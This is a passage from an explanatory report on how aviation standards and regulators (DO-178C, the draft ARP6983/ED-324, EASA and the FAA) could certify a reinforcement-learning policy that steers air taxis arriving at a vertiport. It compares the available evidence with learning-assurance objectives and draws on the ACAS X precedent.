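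DO-178C's measure of test coverage is also of little use for a network. At DAL C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At DAL B, they must also produce every outcome of every decision, and at DAL A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. The code that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions in loops, so a few seconds of simulated flight could run every statement and reveal almost nothing about whether the turns are safe.

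A developer can still use the standard to show that the onboard program accurately reproduces the trained network's outputs, but an exact copy of a bad policy would also pass. Learning assurance is meant to provide the missing evidence that the trained network itself does what is required.

### The draft standard for machine learning

A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE has worked on a standard for machine learning in aviation since 2019. The draft, called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, treats one or more learned models, together with the data processing they need, as a single "machine learning constituent". Existing standards still apply to the rest of the aircraft, and engineers still have to classify the consequences of each failure.

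In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE described three limits on the first issue:

- The model must not change after training.
- It must have learned by supervised learning, which means from examples with known correct answers.
- Its DAL must be C or lower. If the safety assessment requires A or B, developers cannot use the standard.

The arrival policy meets only the first of these conditions. Its parameters stay fixed in flight, but it was trained by reinforcement learning, and it would qualify for DAL C only if something else prevented its worst mistakes from causing a collision.

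A developer might try to satisfy the supervised-learning condition by recording the policy's turns and training a second network to copy them. The second network would have learned from examples, but nobody would have shown that the examples were correct. This is less of a problem for the VCAS and HCAS networks, because they copy reference tables that engineers can check separately.

The committee has missed its publication date. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication for June. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target date of 30 June 2027. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue of the standard, but in 2025 it gave no date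 for that issue.

If the standard is published, authorities must still recognise it before it becomes an accepted route to certification. The FAA, for example, recognises DO-178C in an advisory circular, AC 20-115D.

### EASA's proposed rules and its concept paper

EASA is working on two kinds of document with different legal status. A notice of proposed amendment is a draft of future regulatory material, while a concept paper is guidance in which the agency works out what it may later require.

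EASA published the notice, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA explains that it proposes specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without known answers. EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, which also describes the proposal's current coverage. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had still not responded to them, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, and a second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

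The concept paper is further ahead. According to EASA (2026), Proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, extends the agency's technical guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations with no human present, but it is not binding. The consultation ended on 12 August, but on 5 December EASA still offered only the proposed version for download. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the current rulemaking task, bases it on the previous issue, from March 2024. A developer can therefore use the new guidance on reinforcement learning to prepare, but cannot obtain approval simply by following it.

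Until rules exist, EASA can write special conditions for a single project, as it did for small eVTOL aircraft in general. In its 2023 AI roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers, which dealt with systems that support pilots and controllers, to certification projects through special conditions. In *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, Dubois named runway overrun warnings as the likely first application, followed by traffic detection. The arrival policy steers the aircraft instead of issuing warnings, which a pilot can ignore when they are mistaken.

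EASA is nevertheless considering automatic separation. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes among possible uses of AI detect-and-avoid systems and conflict management in U-space, Europe's digital traffic services for drones.

### The FAA

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. The arrival policy would count as learned AI, which is easier to assess. The FAA intends to proceed in steps, starting with lower-risk uses to gain experience, and to rely on industry standards where it can.

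The roadmap is a plan for developing assurance methods, so a manufacturer can't cite it as proof that a network is safe. The manufacturer would have to agree with the FAA on what evidence to provide for its aircraft. The delay to ARP6983 also matters in the United States, because the FAA prefers industry standards and a manufacturer of a learned policy has no finished one to propose.

### How much authority would the policy have?

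EASA classifies AI into four levels by how much authority people hand over to it, and summarised them for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). Proposed Issue 03 divides Level 3, the highest, into 3A and 3B, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on Issue 03's opening chapters. The last column applies the levels to arrivals.

| Level | Human role | Example at a vertiport |
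|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does not interact with the AI directly | Software analyses traffic data in the background |
| 1 | Makes every decision | A display suggests a heading to the pilot |
| 2 | Oversees the AI and can override it | The policy steers while a pilot on board watches |
| 3A | Steps in from a distance when alerted | The policy steers, with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | None | The policy steers by itself |

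The policy as Waltz and colleagues designed it belongs at Level 3B because it issues a turn command every second without human approval. NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2, so a pilotless version falls outside the proposal because of its level as well as its training method.

Putting a pilot on board would nominally bring the design down to Level 2, but the pilot would need time to notice a mistake and respond. In the simulated head-on encounter, two aircraft each flying at 13 m/s must start turning before they are within 264 m of each other. If the pilots take five seconds to respond, as in the ACAS X tests, the aircraft close another 130 m, so the pilots would need a warning at 394 m. In a ring of 25 aircraft, neighbours are only 150 m apart. They fly in the same direction, so they are not normally on a collision course, but a sudden wrong turn would leave little time to intervene.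 EASA cautions that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the role must be workable.

A supervisor on the ground would have the same problem, along with radio delays, and might have several aircraft to watch. For Level 3, Proposed Issue 03 offers another possibility. mefby describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring a human would otherwise do. A safety filter is an obvious candidate for part of that role because it can act within a second. But it would have to be actually independent of the policy. If both use the same false position report, neither can correct the other.

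### Which DAL would it need?

If nothing else could prevent a collision after a wrong turn, the policy would need DAL A. The draft standard would therefore be unusable for it, even if the committee extended the standard to cover reinforcement learning.

Engineers can lower the policy's DAL by adding an independent safeguard. ARP4754B, the guideline for developing whole aircraft systems, covers the case where two independent functions must both fail before a catastrophe can happen. Developers can then build one function to DAL A and the other to DAL C, or both to DAL B. An arrival system could use the first option, with a DAL A filter and a DAL C policy, which would put the policy at the draft standard's limit.

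The quality of the policy would still matter, because the more often the filter has to prevent a collision, the more reliable it must be and the harder it is to certify. Suppose collisions must stay below one per billion flight hours. If the filter has to prevent a collision once every 100 hours, it can fail in no more than one intervention in 10 million. If it has to do so only once every 10,000 hours, it can fail in one in 100,000. This counts against training methods that leave a policy dependent on the filter's corrections.

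EASA is also considering a "net safety benefit" credit, which mefby describes. An AI system that demonstrably improves safety overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one step, unless its failure would be catastrophic. An arrival policy that needed DAL A would not qualify, but one that needed DAL B might drop to C. Its developer would have to show that it improves safety over some alternative, and nobody has compared the arrival policy with a central schedule or with MVP.

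### What evidence could a developer offer now?

Christensen and colleagues summarise EASA's learning-assurance objectives, which include a measurable limit on how much worse a model may perform on new data, tests against a formal specification, and stable behaviour throughout the operational design domain. EASA's conference paper adds questions about the intended function, the data and monitoring in service. The table compares these objectives and questions with the evidence from the 2024 arrival study.

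| Objective | Available evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Defined function and operating limits | Stated airspace, speeds and traffic levels | No wind, departures or full-size aircraft |
| Tests against a specification | Counts of accidents, incidents and early entries | No counts for containment, no energy requirement |
| Limit on errors in new situations | At most 1.7% of runs with an accident, if all 180 runs were clean | Far above any acceptable rate, and valid only for similar simulated traffic |
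| Robustness | Tests with position errors that change every second | Lasting errors, lost messages, other operators' policies |
| Suitable training data | A repeatable simulator with published code | No check of the simulator against real air taxis |
| Monitoring in service | Recorded observations can be replayed exactly | No method for spotting a decline in performance |

A developer could close some of these gaps by running more simulations, such as ones that count how often aircraft leave the circle or that add wind. Showing that the simulator matches real air taxi traffic will not be possible until such traffic exists.

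The objective for training data needs the most reinterpretation. In supervised learning, an assessor can check whether the examples are labelled correctly. The arrival network generated its own data by flying in a simulator, and a reward formula took the place of the labels. A sensible review would therefore have to cover the formula and the simulator, as well as the choice of algorithm, the actions open to the aircraft, and what the other aircraft do during training. An assessor examining the formula would find, for instance, that the penalty for leaving the airspace starts at 1,000 m from the centre, although the airspace ends at 800 m.

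Developers of conventional software can often show that a small code change affects only one function, but this is harder to show when a network is retrained. When Waltz and colleagues changed only the random seed, some networks learned to circle clockwise and others anticlockwise. An authority would therefore have good reason to treat every retrained network as a new design that needs its own tests.

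Developers also have to choose their own methods, because EASA specifies what they must show but not which tools to use. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) covers some of the early steps, starting with a description of how people will use the system, then dividing the system into functions and deriving the operating conditions for the learned part. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments, to reinforcement learning. Its example is a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without colliding. Developers can use these methods to organise the evidence for an arrival policy, but they still have to produce that evidence. No authority has adopted either method as a standard route to approval.

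### How ACAS X won acceptance

Authorities have already accepted one collision avoidance system whose decisions nobody wrote by hand. The rules in TCAS, the older system on airliners, are the work of engineers. For its successor, ACAS X, the developers instead wrote a model of how aircraft move and a list of costs, for example for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) or an unnecessary alert. A computer then found the advice with the lowest expected cost in each situation by solving:

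J(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) J(s′) ]

J(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s onwards, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advice a, and P gives the probability of each next state s′. Reinforcement learning methods often approximate a solution to a similar equation, with rewards in place of costs. The ACAS X developers specified the probabilities P and solved the equation for every state on a grid, whereas the arrival network learned from the states its training flights reached.

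The result was a table of numbers, which made certification much easier. Engineers can read any entry and recompute it from the published model, and conventional, traceable software can look it up in flight. RTCA published a standard for the airliner version, DO-385, in 2018, and the FAA approves equipment against it under a technical standard order, TSO-C219. The neural networks that Reluplex checked, though well known in verification research, were only research prototypes, so they are not evidence that authorities accepted a neural network.

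The optimisation itself did not count as proof of safety either. The developers still had to compare ACAS X with TCAS, which had already been in service for decades, in millions of simulated encounters. They also had to search for rare failures and test the system in flight. The whole effort took about a decade.

An arrival policy could follow much of this path, but it would start with fewer advantages. ACAS X gives one of a few commands, such as "climb", which a pilot normally carries out on airliners. It acts only when separation has already failed, so most flights never need it, whereas the arrival policy would steer every aircraft throughout its wait. ACAS X also had an existing system to improve on and a record of real encounters to test against, while air taxi arrivals have neither.

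The precedent therefore helps only with the objection that the behaviour came out of a computation. An authority can accept such behaviour, provided the developer can explain the computation, examine its results and test them against realistic traffic.

### Roles that might be open sooner

Reinforcement learning might enter service first where criticality and autonomy are both low. A system that only advises, and whose errors only cause delay, needs much less evidence than one that steers passenger aircraft by itself.

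The most familiar option is to advise a pilot. A cockpit assistant that helps crews compare options was one of ten finalists in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference, and AVweb quotes its maker as saying the pilot remains the decision-maker. The arrival network would have to change, because no pilot can follow a new turn command every second. It might instead suggest a heading to hold for half a minute, which would require retraining with realistic response times. Some pilots would also decline the advice, so the other aircraft would have to cope with traffic that does not follow the shared policy.

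A learned system could play a less critical role on the ground, proposing a landing order to a vertiport controller while a separate program checks every gap and battery limit before anyone uses it. EASA suggests that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. Engineers could go further and use the arrival policy only as a design tool. In training, the policy produced a one-way ring around the vertiport. Engineers could turn that pattern into a written procedure with a fixed direction, speed and spacing, then certify it without putting the network on any aircraft.

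The remaining option keeps the network in control but gives it a certified backup. This preserves most of what the arrival study aimed for, but the backup has to do more than in the other options. A filter proved safe for two aircraft is not enough in crowded airspace. Reserved circles work for any number of aircraft, but fewer than 16 circles fit into the tested airspace. The backup would also need trustworthy positions from a source that does not fail together with the policy's source. A developer would still need a special condition for the policy, because neither the draft standard nor EASA's proposed rules cover reinforcement learning at any DAL.
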